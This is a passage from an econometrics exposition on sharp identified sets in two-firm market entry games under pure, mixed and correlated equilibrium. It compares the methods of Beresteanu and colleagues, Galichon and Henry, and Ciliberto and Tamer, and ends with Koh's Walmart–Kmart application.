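Checking one outcome at a time would not have revealed this. At this θ, the share of empty markets is at most 0.284 and the share with two firms is at least 0.025, and the data satisfy both limits. But the mixed equilibrium that adds empty markets also adds markets with two firms, so no selection rule can come as close to both limits at once as the data do.

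### Why mixed strategies need infinitely many inequalities

When players use only pure strategies, it is enough to check price lists made up of zeros and ones. Beresteanu and colleagues prove this in Theorem D.1, and splitting a price list into layers shows why. Adding 1 to every price in the example gives (2, 1, 1, 0) and raises both sides of the inequality by 1, so the condition is unchanged. The new list has two layers, a payment of 1 for every outcome except (1,1) and a further payment of 1 for (0,0). In a market where all the equilibria are pure, the best-paid equilibrium earns every layer that any of the equilibria could earn. The highest payment for the whole list is therefore the sum of the highest payments for its layers, so adding up the inequalities for the layers gives the inequality for the list. Every price list can be split into layers this way, and a game with n outcomes has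 only 2ⁿ different layers.

Each layer corresponds to a set of outcomes A. The average payment in the data is the share of markets with an outcome in A. The highest possible payment is 1 in a market where at least one outcome in A is an equilibrium and 0 elsewhere, so its average is the capacity of A. The inequalities for payments of zero and one are therefore those in Galichon and Henry's theorem, and under pure strategies the two methods give the same set. Beresteanu and colleagues state this equivalence as Theorem D.2 and call the two characterisations dual. The equivalence holds under either repair for markets without a pure-strategy equilibrium.

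The argument about layers fails when firms can use mixed strategies. Take θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 and let both shocks be 0.25, so that in the mixed equilibrium each firm enters with probability 1/4. The layer that equals 1 everywhere except at (1,1) has expected value 1 in a pure equilibrium and 15/16 in the mixed one. The layer that equals 1 only at (0,0) has expected value 0 in a pure equilibrium and 9/16 in the mixed one. No single equilibrium maximises both expected values, so adding the two maxima overstates what a selection rule can achieve.

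This explains the example. The shares (0.280, 0.347, 0.347, 0.026) satisfy all 14 inequalities for sets of outcomes, including those for the two layers, where 0.974 is below the limit of 0.975 and 0.280 is below 0.284. Adding the two layers' limits gives 1.259 for the list (2, 1, 1, 0), but the true limit is 1.249. The list's average value in the data is 1.254, which is below the sum of the layers' limits but above the true limit.

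With mixed strategies, infinitely many inequalities are necessary because the mixed equilibrium changes continuously with the shocks. Suppose each outcome has a weight, and the selection rule maximizes the weighted sum of outcome shares. Changing the weight on a market with two firms from −1 to −2 shrinks the part of the multiplicity region where the rule selects the mixed equilibrium, which changes the outcome shares. As the weights vary, these shares trace out a curved surface, which no finite list of linear inequalities can describe. With pure strategies, the set of equilibria is constant within each of finitely many regions of shock values, so the Aumann expectation has flat sides and finitely many corners, and finitely many inequalities are enough to describe it.

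Checking infinitely many inequalities is manageable because it only requires maximising a concave function. The average payment in the data is linear in u, and the highest achievable payment is convex in u because it is an average of maxima of linear functions. The first minus the second is therefore concave, so any local maximum is global and standard software can find it. In a two-firm game with observed characteristics, Beresteanu and colleagues needed about 10 to 25 iterations per candidate θ. The size of the problem depends on the number of outcomes, not on the number of equilibria or simulated shocks. The problem has to be solved again at each value of x, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of values.

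As with pure strategies, the harder step is finding the equilibria, which now include mixed ones, for many simulated draws of the shocks. Beresteanu and colleagues recommend the program Gambit for this and acknowledge that it limits the method to games with few players. They note that once firms may randomise, the simpler bounds of Andrews, Berry and Jia and of Ciliberto and Tamer need the same list of equilibria, as do methods that estimate a selection rule. The sharp set requires more computation only when checking a candidate parameter value, which takes a maximisation instead of a few comparisons.

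The test works with any theory of play that yields a set of outcome distributions for each shock value, including correlated equilibrium. In their supplement, Beresteanu and colleagues also apply it to level-1 rationality, the much weaker assumption that each firm's choice is a best response to something its rival might do. A firm with a shock between 0 and −θ_j may then enter or stay out, even if the rival is certain to enter. Randomising adds nothing here, because the pure outcomes it mixes are already possible, so 14 inequalities are enough. In a simulated example with true effects of −1.15 and −1.40, level-1 rationality gives only upper limits for the two parameters. The limits are −0.54 and −0.61 for the sharp set, −0.15 and −0.26 for bounds of the Ciliberto-Tamer type, and −0.02 for both parameters with upper bounds alone. Unlike the sharp set, the simpler bounds come close to allowing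 that competition has no effect.

### An experiment with 360 data-generating processes

The upper bounds of Andrews, Berry and Jia put weight 1 on a single outcome and 0 on the others. Ciliberto and Tamer add lower bounds, which put weight −1 on a single outcome and 0 on the others. The Ciliberto-Tamer bounds form the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the Aumann expectation, and they keep θ if the observed shares fall inside this box. They keep too many values of θ when the box is much larger than the Aumann expectation.

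Beresteanu and colleagues measured the difference in the two-firm game without characteristics. They used 360 data-generating processes, combining 36 pairs of true values (θ_1 between −1.8 and −0.8, θ_2 between −1.7 and −0.7) with ten selection rules. The multiplicity region contained between 7 and 21 per cent of markets. For each process, they computed the outcome shares and then the sets that the three methods give.

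The sharp set was between 20 and 97 per cent smaller than the Ciliberto-Tamer set, and the reduction was below 25 per cent in only 6 per cent of the processes. The table shows the process with the median result. In its contested markets, the firms play (0,1) half of the time, (1,0) a quarter and the mixed equilibrium a quarter.

| | θ_1 | θ_2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Andrews, Berry and Jia | −1.82 to −0.53 | −1.82 to −0.59 |
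| Ciliberto and Tamer | −1.82 to −0.57 | −1.82 to −0.64 |
| Sharp set | −1.51 to −0.58 | −1.55 to −0.64 |

The sharp intervals are 26 and 23 per cent narrower than the Ciliberto-Tamer intervals, and the sharp set has 57 per cent less area. Nearly all of the narrowing is at the lower end. When competition is strong, the two firms can rarely both make money, so a lot of randomising is needed to explain the markets with two firms. That much randomising would also leave more markets empty than there are in the data, but bounds on one outcome at a time miss this because they do not consider two-firm and empty markets together.

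The gains were similar after Beresteanu and colleagues added observed characteristics, which took four values for one firm and five for the other. In three processes, the set for each firm's four parameters was 33 to 64 per cent smaller than the Ciliberto-Tamer bounds.

The reductions are much larger than the few thousandths gained in the four-firm game, but the design favours them because the firms play the mixed equilibrium in at least a quarter of the contested markets under all ten selection rules. The experiment does not show how the methods compare when firms rarely randomise.

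### The worked data again

In the hand-worked example, a fair coin decides which firm gets each contested market, and the firms never randomise. If a researcher who does not know this allows for mixed strategies, the sharp set stays the same, even though a new equilibrium is added to the pure ones.

The reason is the share of empty markets, which is 1/4 at every θ under pure strategies. In the multiplicity region, the mixed equilibrium leaves the market empty with probability (1 − σ_1)(1 − σ_2), which is positive except on the region's edges. If firms played it in any noticeable share of markets, more than a quarter of all markets would be empty. Exactly a quarter are, so the selection rule must choose (1,0) or (0,1) in practically every market in that region. The sharp set is again the curve from (−1.33, −0.60) through (−1, −1) to (−0.60, −1.33). Parameters with opposite signs do not fit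 either, because firms would play the mixed equilibrium in markets without a pure one, which would raise the share of empty markets above a quarter.

The Ciliberto-Tamer bounds gave exactly this curve under pure strategies, but they are much looser when the firms may randomise. The share of markets with two firms can now lie anywhere between Φ(θ_1)Φ(θ_2) and the higher share that would result if the firms randomised in every contested market. The point (−1.1, −1.1) satisfies the bounds, but it explains the observed share of 0.025 only if the firms randomise in some markets, and the share of empty markets shows that they do not. The bounds give a two-dimensional area instead of a curve, and each θ can be as low as about −2.8.

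The result depends on the researcher knowing what a monopolist would earn on average. If profits included an unknown constant, the researcher could no longer say that a quarter of markets must be empty, and would find it harder to rule out randomising. When the constant is known, the data can also refute pure strategies. If the firms at θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 randomised in all contested markets, 28.4 per cent of markets would be empty, and no negative values of θ_1 and θ_2 would fit the data under pure strategies.

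### What the two teams claimed

Galichon and Henry write that, to the best of their knowledge, the paper they circulated in 2006 was the first to construct the identified set for pure strategies. They call the work of Beresteanu and coauthors fundamental and the first to solve the problem for mixed strategies. Beresteanu and coauthors, whose first draft dates from February 2007, call Galichon and Henry's work important and complementary. They add that Beresteanu and Molinari had also used Artstein's result in 2006, for predictions from interval data.

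The two teams disagree about how widely the capacity approach applies. Beresteanu and colleagues say that it does not extend to mixed strategies in general, or to other solution concepts such as correlated equilibrium. Galichon and Henry agree that the set of mixed equilibria no longer leads to a capacity of the usual kind, and that their flow program no longer works. But they claim to go beyond Beresteanu and colleagues' results in two ways.

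One is a convex program for any game with finitely many outcomes. Galichon and Henry restate the condition of Beresteanu and coauthors in terms of functions f on the outcomes, which are the same thing as price lists. The highest achievable payment minus the payment in the data is a convex function of f, and θ is in the sharp set if this function is never negative. Since only relative prices matter, they can fix the price of one outcome, first at 1 and then at −1, and minimise over the other prices each time. They present this as an advance on the 2009 working paper by Beresteanu and coauthors, which they describe as characterising the set by a continuum of inequalities. But the article that Beresteanu and coauthors published in 2011 solves the same problem with the sign reversed and the prices scaled differently, so neither program is much better than the other.

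The other claim is that a finite list of inequalities is enough for many games, even with mixed strategies. Galichon and Henry redefine the capacity of a set of outcomes B as the average, over the shocks, of the highest probability that any equilibrium gives to B. They then use a condition from Lloyd Shapley, which requires this highest probability to be submodular in B at almost every shock value. According to their Theorem 5, when a game meets the condition, θ is in the sharp set if and only if no set of outcomes has a larger share in the data than its redefined capacity. They also prove that a game meets the condition whenever it has at most one equilibrium in which players randomise, however many pure-strategy equilibria it has.

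The two-firm entry game has at most one mixed equilibrium, so by Theorem 5, 14 inequalities should be enough for it. But at θ_1 = θ_2 = −1, the shares (0.280, 0.347, 0.347, 0.026) satisfy all 14, and no selection rule can produce them. The proof of Theorem 5 seems to go wrong where it computes the highest achievable payment by adding up layers, which is valid when all the equilibria are pure but not when one is mixed. On this evidence, Beresteanu and colleagues are right that the capacity approach does not give the sharp set under mixed strategies, even in the simplest entry game.

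Galichon and Henry's inequalities still follow from the model, so they give an outer set. Their study of care for elderly parents uses these inequalities and allows the children to randomise, so its confidence region may be larger than necessary. The study's findings about distance and first-born daughters remain valid because they rest on values that the inequalities exclude.

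## Two firms in correlated equilibrium: does the larger set generalise the Nash result?

In a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium, each firm randomises independently, so its draw carries no information about what its rival will do. Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, does not require this independence. The theorem of Beresteanu and colleagues applies to it without change, so their method generalises. But the identified set under correlated equilibrium contains every parameter value that fits under Nash play and usually many more, so a researcher who believes that firms play Nash equilibria can use it only as an outer set.

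### Private recommendations

Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022), in *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, illustrate correlated equilibrium with two cars that meet at a crossing. A traffic light draws a pair of signals at random, and each driver sees only their own. The distribution of signals is a correlated equilibrium if neither driver gains by disobeying while the other obeys. A contested market is similar, since each firm wants to enter only if the other stays out.

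In the entry game, imagine a mediator who draws one of the four outcomes from a distribution that both firms know, and tells each firm privately whether to enter. The mediator need not exist. The firms might act on reports from two consultants who worked from the same market study, for example. Write γ_00, γ_10, γ_01 and γ_11 for the probabilities of (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if

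- γ_10 ε_1 + γ_11(ε_1 + θ_1) ≥ 0, so that firm 1 follows advice to enter;
- γ_00 ε_1 + γ_01(ε_1 + θ_1) ≤ 0, so that firm 1 follows advice to stay out;
- γ_01 ε_2 + γ_11(ε_2 + θ_2) ≥ 0, so that firm 2 follows advice to enter;
- γ_00 ε_2 + γ_10(ε_2 + θ_2) ≤ 0, so that firm 2 follows advice to stay out.

The first condition requires that firm 1's expected profit from entering, when it is advised to enter, is not negative. Given that advice, firm 2 stays out with probability γ_10/(γ_10 + γ_11), and multiplying the expected profit by γ_10 + γ_11 gives the expression above. The other three conditions work in the same way. All four are linear in the probabilities, so the correlated equilibria at given shocks form a polytope, a convex body with flat sides.

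Outside the multiplicity region, the polytope is a single point because at least one firm has an action that is best whatever its rival does, and the rival's best reply to that action determines the outcome. Inside the region, for example when θ_1 = θ_2 = −1 and both shocks equal 0.5, the four conditions imply that neither γ_00 nor γ_11 can exceed γ_10 or γ_01, and the polytope has five vertices.

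| Vertex | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 enters alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm 2 enters alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Never both firms | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Never an empty market | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last two vertices are not Nash equilibria, but both pass the test. Under "never an empty market", a firm advised to enter knows that its rival is equally likely to be in or out. It earns 0.5 half the time and loses 0.5 half the time, so it breaks even on average and has no reason to disobey. A firm advised to stay out knows that its rival is entering, so it would lose 0.5 by entering too. Under "never both firms", a firm advised to enter knows that it will be alone and earn 0.5. A firm advised to stay out would only break even on average by entering, so it has no reason to disobey.

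The probability that both firms enter can therefore be as high as 1/3, compared with zero in pure-strategy play and 1/4 in the mixed equilibrium. For other shocks in the region, let r_j = ε_j/(−θ_j), which rises from 0 to 1 as firm j's shock crosses the region. The probability of (1,1) is r_1r_2 in the mixed equilibrium and at most r_1r_2/(r_1 + r_2 − r_1r_2) in a correlated equilibrium.

*The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games* (Calvó-Armengol) shows that the set of correlated equilibria typically has five vertices in two-player, two-action games where neither player has a dominant strategy and each wants to do the opposite of the other. The averages of the Nash equilibria form only a triangle. This matters for identification because a selection rule can already average over Nash equilibria by picking different ones in different markets. A public signal that both firms see, such as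 a report in the trade press, would therefore add nothing to the model. Only private signals extend the set beyond the triangle, by adding the two vertices at the bottom of the table.

### The same theorem with a different random set

In the second part of Appendix E of their supplement, Beresteanu and colleagues replace Q_θ, the set of outcome probabilities under Nash play, with C_θ, the set of correlated equilibria, which also varies with the shocks. The test of a parameter value is otherwise the same. For a vector u that assigns a value to each outcome, h(C_θ, u) is now the highest average value that any correlated equilibrium gives at the realised shocks.

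Correlated equilibria form a convex set at each shock value, so the theorem no longer relies on averaging over the shocks to fill the gaps between equilibria. The researcher also no longer has to find every equilibrium, because h(C_θ, u) can be computed with a linear program, which maximises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. With two firms, this only requires comparing five vertices. With six firms, the program has 64 unknown probabilities and 12 obedience conditions. A computer solves it almost instantly, whereas listing all the Nash equilibria of a six-player game can be very slow.

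Galichon and Henry's inequalities for sets of outcomes are not enough to give the sharp identified set under correlated equilibrium. Suppose that in every market both shocks equal 0.5, that θ_1 = θ_2 = −1, and that the observed shares of (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) are 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The inequalities limit the share of each set of outcomes to the largest probability that a correlated equilibrium can give it, which can be read from the table. The data satisfy all 14 limits. For example, the limit for an empty market is 1/3. Yet no correlated equilibrium produces these shares. Firm 1 stays out in half of the markets, and firm 2 is also out in 60 per cent of those, so firm 1 would gain by entering when advised to stay out. A weighted sum of the shares, with weight 1 on (0,0) and −1 on (0,1), reveals the problem, because it equals 0.1 in the data and is never more than 0 in a correlated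 equilibrium.

Bounds on the probabilities of single outcomes miss restrictions on combinations of outcomes. An empty market can have probability 1/3, and so can a market with two firms, but their combined probability cannot exceed 1/2. The upper and lower bounds of Ciliberto and Tamer do not impose this limit.

### Why the sets are nested, and when they are not

At any shock value, a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is a mixed one in which each firm plays one action with probability 1. A mixed equilibrium is in turn a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws the two firms' actions independently, using the equilibrium probabilities, and recommends to each firm its own action. The recommendation then gives a firm no information about its rival's action. Every action the firm plays with positive probability is a best reply to the rival's mixture, so the firm is willing to follow the recommendation.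 Brandenburg and colleagues accordingly define the Nash equilibria as the points in the polytope of correlated equilibria at which the probability of each outcome is the product of the players' separate action probabilities.

The identified sets are nested in the same order, with the pure-strategy set inside the mixed-strategy set and the mixed-strategy set inside the correlated set. A selection rule that picks only pure equilibria is also valid for a researcher who allows mixed ones, and a rule that picks only Nash equilibria is also valid for a researcher who allows correlated ones. Any rule that reproduces the data at θ under the stronger assumption therefore also does so under the weaker one.

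This proof requires a pure-strategy equilibrium wherever the researcher assumes pure play, so the inclusion can fail if the model is repaired by allowing any outcome at shocks without one. Suppose the small shop and the large store have θ_1 = 1 and θ_2 = −1, and every market without a pure-strategy equilibrium ends up empty, which makes 36.7 per cent of all markets empty. The repaired pure-strategy model allows this, so (1, −1) belongs to its identified set for these data. Under mixed strategies exactly 28.4 per cent of markets must be empty, so (1, −1) does not fit. Allowing correlated play does not change this, because Calvó-Armengol shows that games of this competitive kind have a single correlated equilibrium. The inclusion holds again if the researcher instead restricts θ to values at which a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists.

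### The curve becomes an area

In the worked example, the observed shares are (0.250, 0.362, 0.362, 0.025), and the pure-strategy set is a curve from (−1.33, −0.60) through (−1, −1) to (−0.60, −1.33). The candidate (−1.5, −1.5) is not on the curve. Under pure strategies, it implies that both firms enter in Φ(−1.5)² = 0.4 per cent of markets, but the observed share is 2.5 per cent. Mixed strategies cannot make up the difference, because they would also leave too many markets empty.

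Correlated equilibrium removes this obstacle, because the vertex "never an empty market" adds markets with two firms without adding empty ones. At (−1.5, −1.5), the multiplicity region contains 18.8 per cent of all markets. If the firms played this vertex throughout the region, both would enter in 4.1 per cent of all markets, on top of the 0.4 per cent in which they must. The data require only 2.1 per cent. Selecting this vertex in about half of the region's markets, and (1,0) or (0,1) with equal probability in the rest, reproduces all four shares, so (−1.5, −1.5) is in the correlated set.

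Since no contested market can be empty, the selection rule can use only three vertices: each firm alone, and "never an empty market". The third can only raise the share of markets with two firms above Φ(θ_1)Φ(θ_2), so every θ in the identified set must satisfy Φ(θ_1)Φ(θ_2) ≤ 0.0252. When the two sides are equal, the rule cannot use the third vertex, and only the pure-strategy curve remains. This curve is therefore the upper edge of a two-dimensional area that extends towards stronger competition. Along the line θ_1 = θ_2, the area runs from −1 down to about −3.4, where even playing "never an empty market" in every contested market produces barely enough markets with two firms.

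The upper limit of −0.60 for each parameter does not change. Correlated play cannot make firm 2 enter alone more often than (0,1) is a pure-strategy equilibrium, and this limits θ_1. The data still show that competition hurts both firms, but they no longer distinguish moderate competition from strong competition in which related private signals sometimes lead both firms into the same market.

### Data that no pure-strategy equilibrium can explain

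Beresteanu and colleagues compute the correlated set in a simulation with true values θ_1 = −1.15 and θ_2 = −1.40. In the contested markets, the outcome is (0,0) in 10 per cent, (1,1) in 10 per cent, and (1,0) and (0,1) in 40 per cent each. If these proportions held at every contested shock value, a firm with a shock close to 0 or to −θ_j would disobey its advice, but other rules give the same totals without any firm disobeying. The observed shares are (0.266, 0.365, 0.343, 0.026), though the supplement prints the two middle numbers in the opposite order.

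| | θ_1 | θ_2 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | −1.15 | −1.40 | |
| Andrews, Berry and Jia | −4.475 to −0.485 | −4.585 to −0.625 | |
| Ciliberto and Tamer | −4.475 to −0.585 | −4.585 to −0.725 | 7.9% smaller |
| Sharp set | −4.125 to −0.595 | −4.425 to −0.735 | 23.1% smaller |

The area column compares each set with that of Andrews, Berry and Jia. The sharp set is about a sixth smaller than the Ciliberto-Tamer set, whereas the median reduction in the experiment with mixed Nash strategies was 57 per cent. The gain is probably smaller here because mixed Nash play closely links the number of empty markets to the number with two firms, and correlated equilibria weaken this link. The sharp method uses the link, but bounds on one outcome at a time do not. All three methods exclude a zero effect of competition but allow effects about three times as strong as the true ones.

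The pure-strategy set for these data is empty, because 26.6 per cent of markets have no firm and (0,0) is a pure-strategy equilibrium in only a quarter of markets at any θ. A researcher who assumed pure strategies would learn that the model is wrong, but not that the payoffs are correct and only the assumption about play is at fault. Mixed Nash strategies can produce the same four shares at the true parameter values, with firms randomising in some of the contested markets. The data therefore refute pure-strategy play but do not establish that the firms correlated their actions.

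### A shortcut for Nash play, or a theory of behaviour

Two groups of economists used correlated equilibrium for estimation, with different aims. Yang (2006), in *Correlated Equilibrium and the Estimation of Static Discrete Games with Complete Information*, wanted to estimate games in which firms play Nash equilibria, pure or mixed. The difficulty was finding those equilibria. Since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated one, Yang replaces the hard set with the larger, easier one. The estimator has two steps:

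1. Estimate how often each outcome occurs, given the observed characteristics.
2. Find the parameter values that minimise the average distance between these frequencies and the set of correlated equilibria, which takes a series of linear programs.

Beresteanu and colleagues credit Yang as the first to use the inclusion in this way. The procedure cannot discard a parameter value that fits the data under Nash play, so if no value fits under correlated play, none fits under Nash play either. However, it can lose precision. In the worked example, the sharp set under Nash play is a piece of a curve, while the set under correlated equilibrium includes every pair from (−1, −1) to about (−3.4, −3.4). This loss is unnecessary with two firms, because the Nash equilibria are easy to list. With many firms, listing them may be infeasible, and the larger set may be the only one a researcher can compute.

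Wang and Graham (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game by Observing its Correlated Equilibria*, assume that firms play a correlated equilibrium. For each payoff draw and each outcome, they solve two linear programs to find the lowest and highest probabilities that a correlated equilibrium can give that outcome. Averaging these over draws gives lower and upper bounds on the outcome's share, as in Ciliberto and Tamer's method. To avoid solving the programs again for every candidate θ, they use importance sampling, drawing payoffs once from a fixed distribution and changing only the weight on each draw as θ varies.

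Wang and Graham's bounds define an outer set, even for correlated play. They write that this set is the most one can learn without information about the selection rule, but the theorem of Beresteanu and colleagues gives a smaller one under the same assumptions. In Wang and Graham's simulation, the true values of θ_1 and θ_2 are −0.5 and −1. With 500 markets, the estimated intervals run from −2.31 to 0.96 for θ_1 and from −2.83 to 0.40 for θ_2, so the data do not establish that competition hurts either firm. The intervals are almost as wide with 1,000 markets, which suggests that the width comes mainly from the model rather than the sample size. Part of it may come from a more flexible payoff, in which a firm's shock depends on whether its rival is present. The simulation also has no observed characteristics that might narrow the set.

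Allowing for correlated equilibrium protects a researcher against wrongly assuming Nash play. If firms play Nash equilibria, estimates based on correlated equilibrium are valid but less precise than they could be. If firms correlate their actions and the researcher assumes Nash play, the estimates can exclude the true values. Wang and Graham propose a statistical test of which concept fits better. With unlimited data, however, the test cannot favour Nash equilibrium, because every prediction of the Nash model is also a prediction of the correlated model. The best result for Nash equilibrium is a tie, which would mean that the data can be explained without correlated play but would not rule it out.

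Wang and Graham keep the assumption that firms know each other's payoffs. *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games* (2022) belongs to a literature that relaxes this assumption. It compares Bayes correlated equilibrium, in which players may know more than the researcher assumes, with Bayes stable equilibrium, in which no player wants to deviate even after seeing what the others did.

### Rational firms without an equilibrium

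Correlated equilibrium still requires firms to predict correctly how their rivals' actions relate to their own advice. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives an example of two firms that do not, each so cautious that it stays out of every contested market. No correlated equilibrium allows this, because a firm that knew its rival was staying out would enter. Yet the outcome shares can be the same as under pure-strategy Nash play in which the more profitable firm gets each contested market, if the effect of competition is smaller in the Nash version.

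The two explanations can have opposite policy implications. Suppose the government pays firm 1 a subsidy for entering markets that firm 2 does not enter. Under Nash play, fewer markets go unserved. If the firms are cautious, the subsidy makes some markets that firm 1 would have left to its rival contested, so neither firm enters them, and the number of unserved markets can rise. Kashaev and Salcedo show that researchers can use data to distinguish such theories if each firm has a characteristic of its own that affects profits and varies without limit, a condition as demanding as Tamer's large support.

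Without such data, a researcher who wants to allow for cautious firms needs a weaker assumption than correlated equilibrium. *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer, 2008) studies levels of rationality. At level 1, the lowest, a firm may act on any belief about its rival. A strategy is level-2 rational if it is a best reply to a level-1 rational strategy of the rival, and higher levels are defined in the same way. From level 2 on, the firms play the unique equilibrium wherever there is one, and any outcome is possible in the multiplicity region.

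Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer simulate a game in which the true effect of competition is −0.5 for each firm, with pure-strategy Nash play and firm 2 winning every contested market. The pure-strategy set is small and surrounds the true values, but level-1 rationality gives only upper limits on these effects. A level-1 rational firm may enter alongside a rival because it wrongly expects to be alone, so even a large share of two-firm markets cannot rule out very negative effects. The eight inequalities they use are bounds on single outcomes, which they note are not sharp.

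The level-1 example of Beresteanu and colleagues shows what such bounds miss. The observed shares are 0.505 for no entry, 0.222 for firm 1 alone, 0.200 for firm 2 alone and 0.074 for both firms. A rational firm 1 enters whenever it would profit against a rival, which has probability Φ(θ_1). Firm 1 enters in 29.6 per cent of markets, so Φ(θ_1) ≤ 0.296, and θ_1 can be at most −0.54, the upper limit in the sharp set. The Ciliberto-Tamer bounds do not add the share of markets where firm 1 is alone to the share where it has a rival, so they allow values up to −0.15.

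For the worked data, the effect of each assumption is easiest to see for firms that are alike, with θ_1 = θ_2.

| Assumption about play | Values of θ that fit the data |
|---|---|
| Pure-strategy Nash equilibrium | −1 |
| Mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium | −1 |
| Correlated equilibrium | about −3.4 to −1 |
| Level-2 rationality | −1 and every lower value |
| Level-1 rationality | −1 and every lower value |

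The two levels differ when the firms are not alike. At (−0.7, −5), for example, firm 1 profits in 24 per cent of markets even if firm 2 also enters. A level-2 rational firm 2 anticipates firm 1's entry and almost always stays out of these markets. Firm 1 would then be alone in at least 37.1 per cent of all markets, slightly more than the observed 36.2 per cent, so the pair does not fit at level 2. It does fit at level 1, because a level-1 rational firm 2 might enter some of those 24 per cent anyway.

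Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer conclude that in the two-firm game, level-2 rationality restricts the data in the same way as Nash play with mixed strategies, and Molinari reports this as a similarity between the two. This is true of which outcomes can occur in the multiplicity region, since all four can under either assumption, but not of how often they occur. Under mixed-strategy Nash play, the shocks determine the frequencies, which is why (−1.5, −1.5) is excluded in the worked example. Level-2 rationality lets both firms enter contested markets as often as the data require, without leaving any more markets empty.

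## Walmart and Kmart: computing the set and allowing for a finite sample

In the two-firm game, the regions of payoff shocks have simple formulas, and the worked examples treat the outcome shares as exact. With real data, an economist needs a computer to find the equilibria at many values of the shocks, characteristics and parameters, and estimates the shares from a limited number of markets.

### What a sharp set costs to compute

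Under pure strategies, the computation has four steps:

1. For one candidate θ and one value of x, draw the payoff shocks many times.
2. At each draw, find every equilibrium by checking each outcome for profitable deviations.
3. Count how often each set of equilibria occurs, and use these frequencies to test the candidate, with a list of inequalities or with the flow program.
4. Repeat this for every x and every candidate θ.

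The amount of computation in the second step depends on the number of players and actions. With J players and K actions each, a game has K^J outcomes, and checking one outcome takes J(K − 1) comparisons. If each firm either enters or stays out, each draw takes 8 comparisons with two firms, 384 with six and about 21 million with twenty. Fan and Yang (2024), in *Estimating Discrete Games with Many Firms and Many Decisions*, timed the Ciliberto-Tamer bounds, which need the same list of equilibria, on simulated data with 4,000 markets and 500 draws. One evaluation of the test statistic took 0.3 seconds with two firms, 22 seconds with six and 24 minutes with eight.

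The number of inequalities grows even faster, but many are redundant and the flow program does not use the list, so the third step usually takes less computation than the second.

The amount of computation is proportional to the number of distinct combinations of values that the observed characteristics take. Economists often split each continuous characteristic at its median to limit the number of combinations, but this discards some of the variation that would narrow the identified set.

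The number of parameters is the biggest obstacle to a grid search. With five values for each of 18 parameters, the grid has 3.8 trillion candidates. Henry and colleagues could test about 50 million a day on one node of a computing cluster, so the full grid would take about two centuries.

### Keeping only single outcomes

Koh avoids most of this work by keeping only the upper bounds of Andrews, Berry and Jia, which require that the share of each single outcome not exceed the probability that it is an equilibrium. If the firms' shocks are independent, this probability is the product of each firm's probability that its action is best given what the others do, so it can be computed without finding the other equilibria.

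With logit shocks, each of these probabilities has a formula. Suppose that each firm's shock has the logistic distribution, which resembles the normal but has the simple distribution function F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Firm 1 entering alone is an equilibrium if firm 1 would make money alone, which has probability F(x_1β_1), and firm 2 would lose money by joining, which has probability F(−x_2β_2 − θ_2). The four inequalities are

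P(0,0 | x) ≤ F(−x_1β_1) F(−x_2β_2)

P(1,1 | x) ≤ F(x_1β_1 + θ_1) F(x_2β_2 + θ_2)

P(1,0 | x) ≤ F(x_1β_1) F(−x_2β_2 − θ_2)

P(0,1 | x) ≤ F(−x_1β_1 − θ_1) F(x_2β_2)

Taking logarithms of the third line and moving everything to the left gives

log P(1,0 | x) + log(1 + e^(−x_1β_1)) + log(1 + e^(x_2β_2 + θ_2)) ≤ 0.

The function log(1 + e^z) is convex, because its slope, F(z), rises with z. The expressions in the exponents are linear in the parameters, so the whole left side is a convex function of them. If two parameter values satisfy the inequality, every value on the line between them does too. The other three inequalities have the same property, so the values that satisfy all four at every x form a convex set. A standard solver can find the lowest and highest value of one parameter in such a set without getting stuck at a false optimum, so the researcher does not need to search over a grid.

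The joint inequality for (1,0) and (0,1) removes this property. In the worked example, the bounds on single outcomes give a convex area. Adding the joint inequality leaves only the area's curved edge, which is not convex because the point halfway between its ends lies off the curve. The curve and the area still give the same interval for each parameter, from −1.33 to −0.60. Comparing intervals, as applied work usually does, can therefore hide how much larger an outer set is than the sharp set.

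Convexity does not depend on the logit formula. Koh proves it for any number of players, provided that payoffs are linear in the parameters and the shocks have a log-concave density (one whose logarithm is concave), such as the normal. The proof uses András Prékopa's theorem that integrating some variables out of a log-concave function leaves a log-concave function.

The theorem also lets Koh add a shock λ shared by all firms in a market, such as unobserved local demand. The shock enters each payoff as σλ, where σ measures its importance. The result holds only for a fixed σ because σ multiplies λ, so Koh solves the problem at each σ on a short grid and combines the answers. The method requires pure strategies, but it can still help narrow a search when firms use mixed strategies.

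### Two discount chains in 2,065 counties

Koh's first application uses data that Panle Jia collected for a 2008 study of discount retailing. Walmart has a store in 48 per cent of the 2,065 counties in the data, and Kmart in 19 per cent. Jia treated all the counties as one large game between two networks, but Koh follows the simpler version by Paul Ellickson and Sanjog Misra, in which each county is a separate entry game.

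The characteristics are population, retail sales per person, the urban share of the population, distance from Walmart's headquarters in Bentonville, Arkansas, and indicators for the South and the Midwest. Koh splits the four continuous characteristics at their medians, which leaves 40 combinations in the data. The game has nine payoff parameters, including a competition effect that is the same for both chains and that Koh restricts to be zero or negative.

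Koh computed 99 per cent confidence regions in two ways. The first uses the four bounds on single outcomes. The second adds the inequality for the pair, which makes the list of inequalities sharp, and searches the first region at random for values that also satisfy the added inequality. The table gives the ranges in standard deviations of the total payoff shock.

| Parameter | Single outcomes | Sampled sharp region | Narrower by |
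|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.92 to 1.73 | 1.16 to 1.63 | 42% |
| Retail sales per person | −0.02 to 1.74 | 0.42 to 1.37 | 46% |
| Urban share | 0.02 to 2.44 | 0.88 to 2.07 | 51% |
| Effect of competition | −0.95 to 0.00 | −0.86 to −0.10 | 20% |
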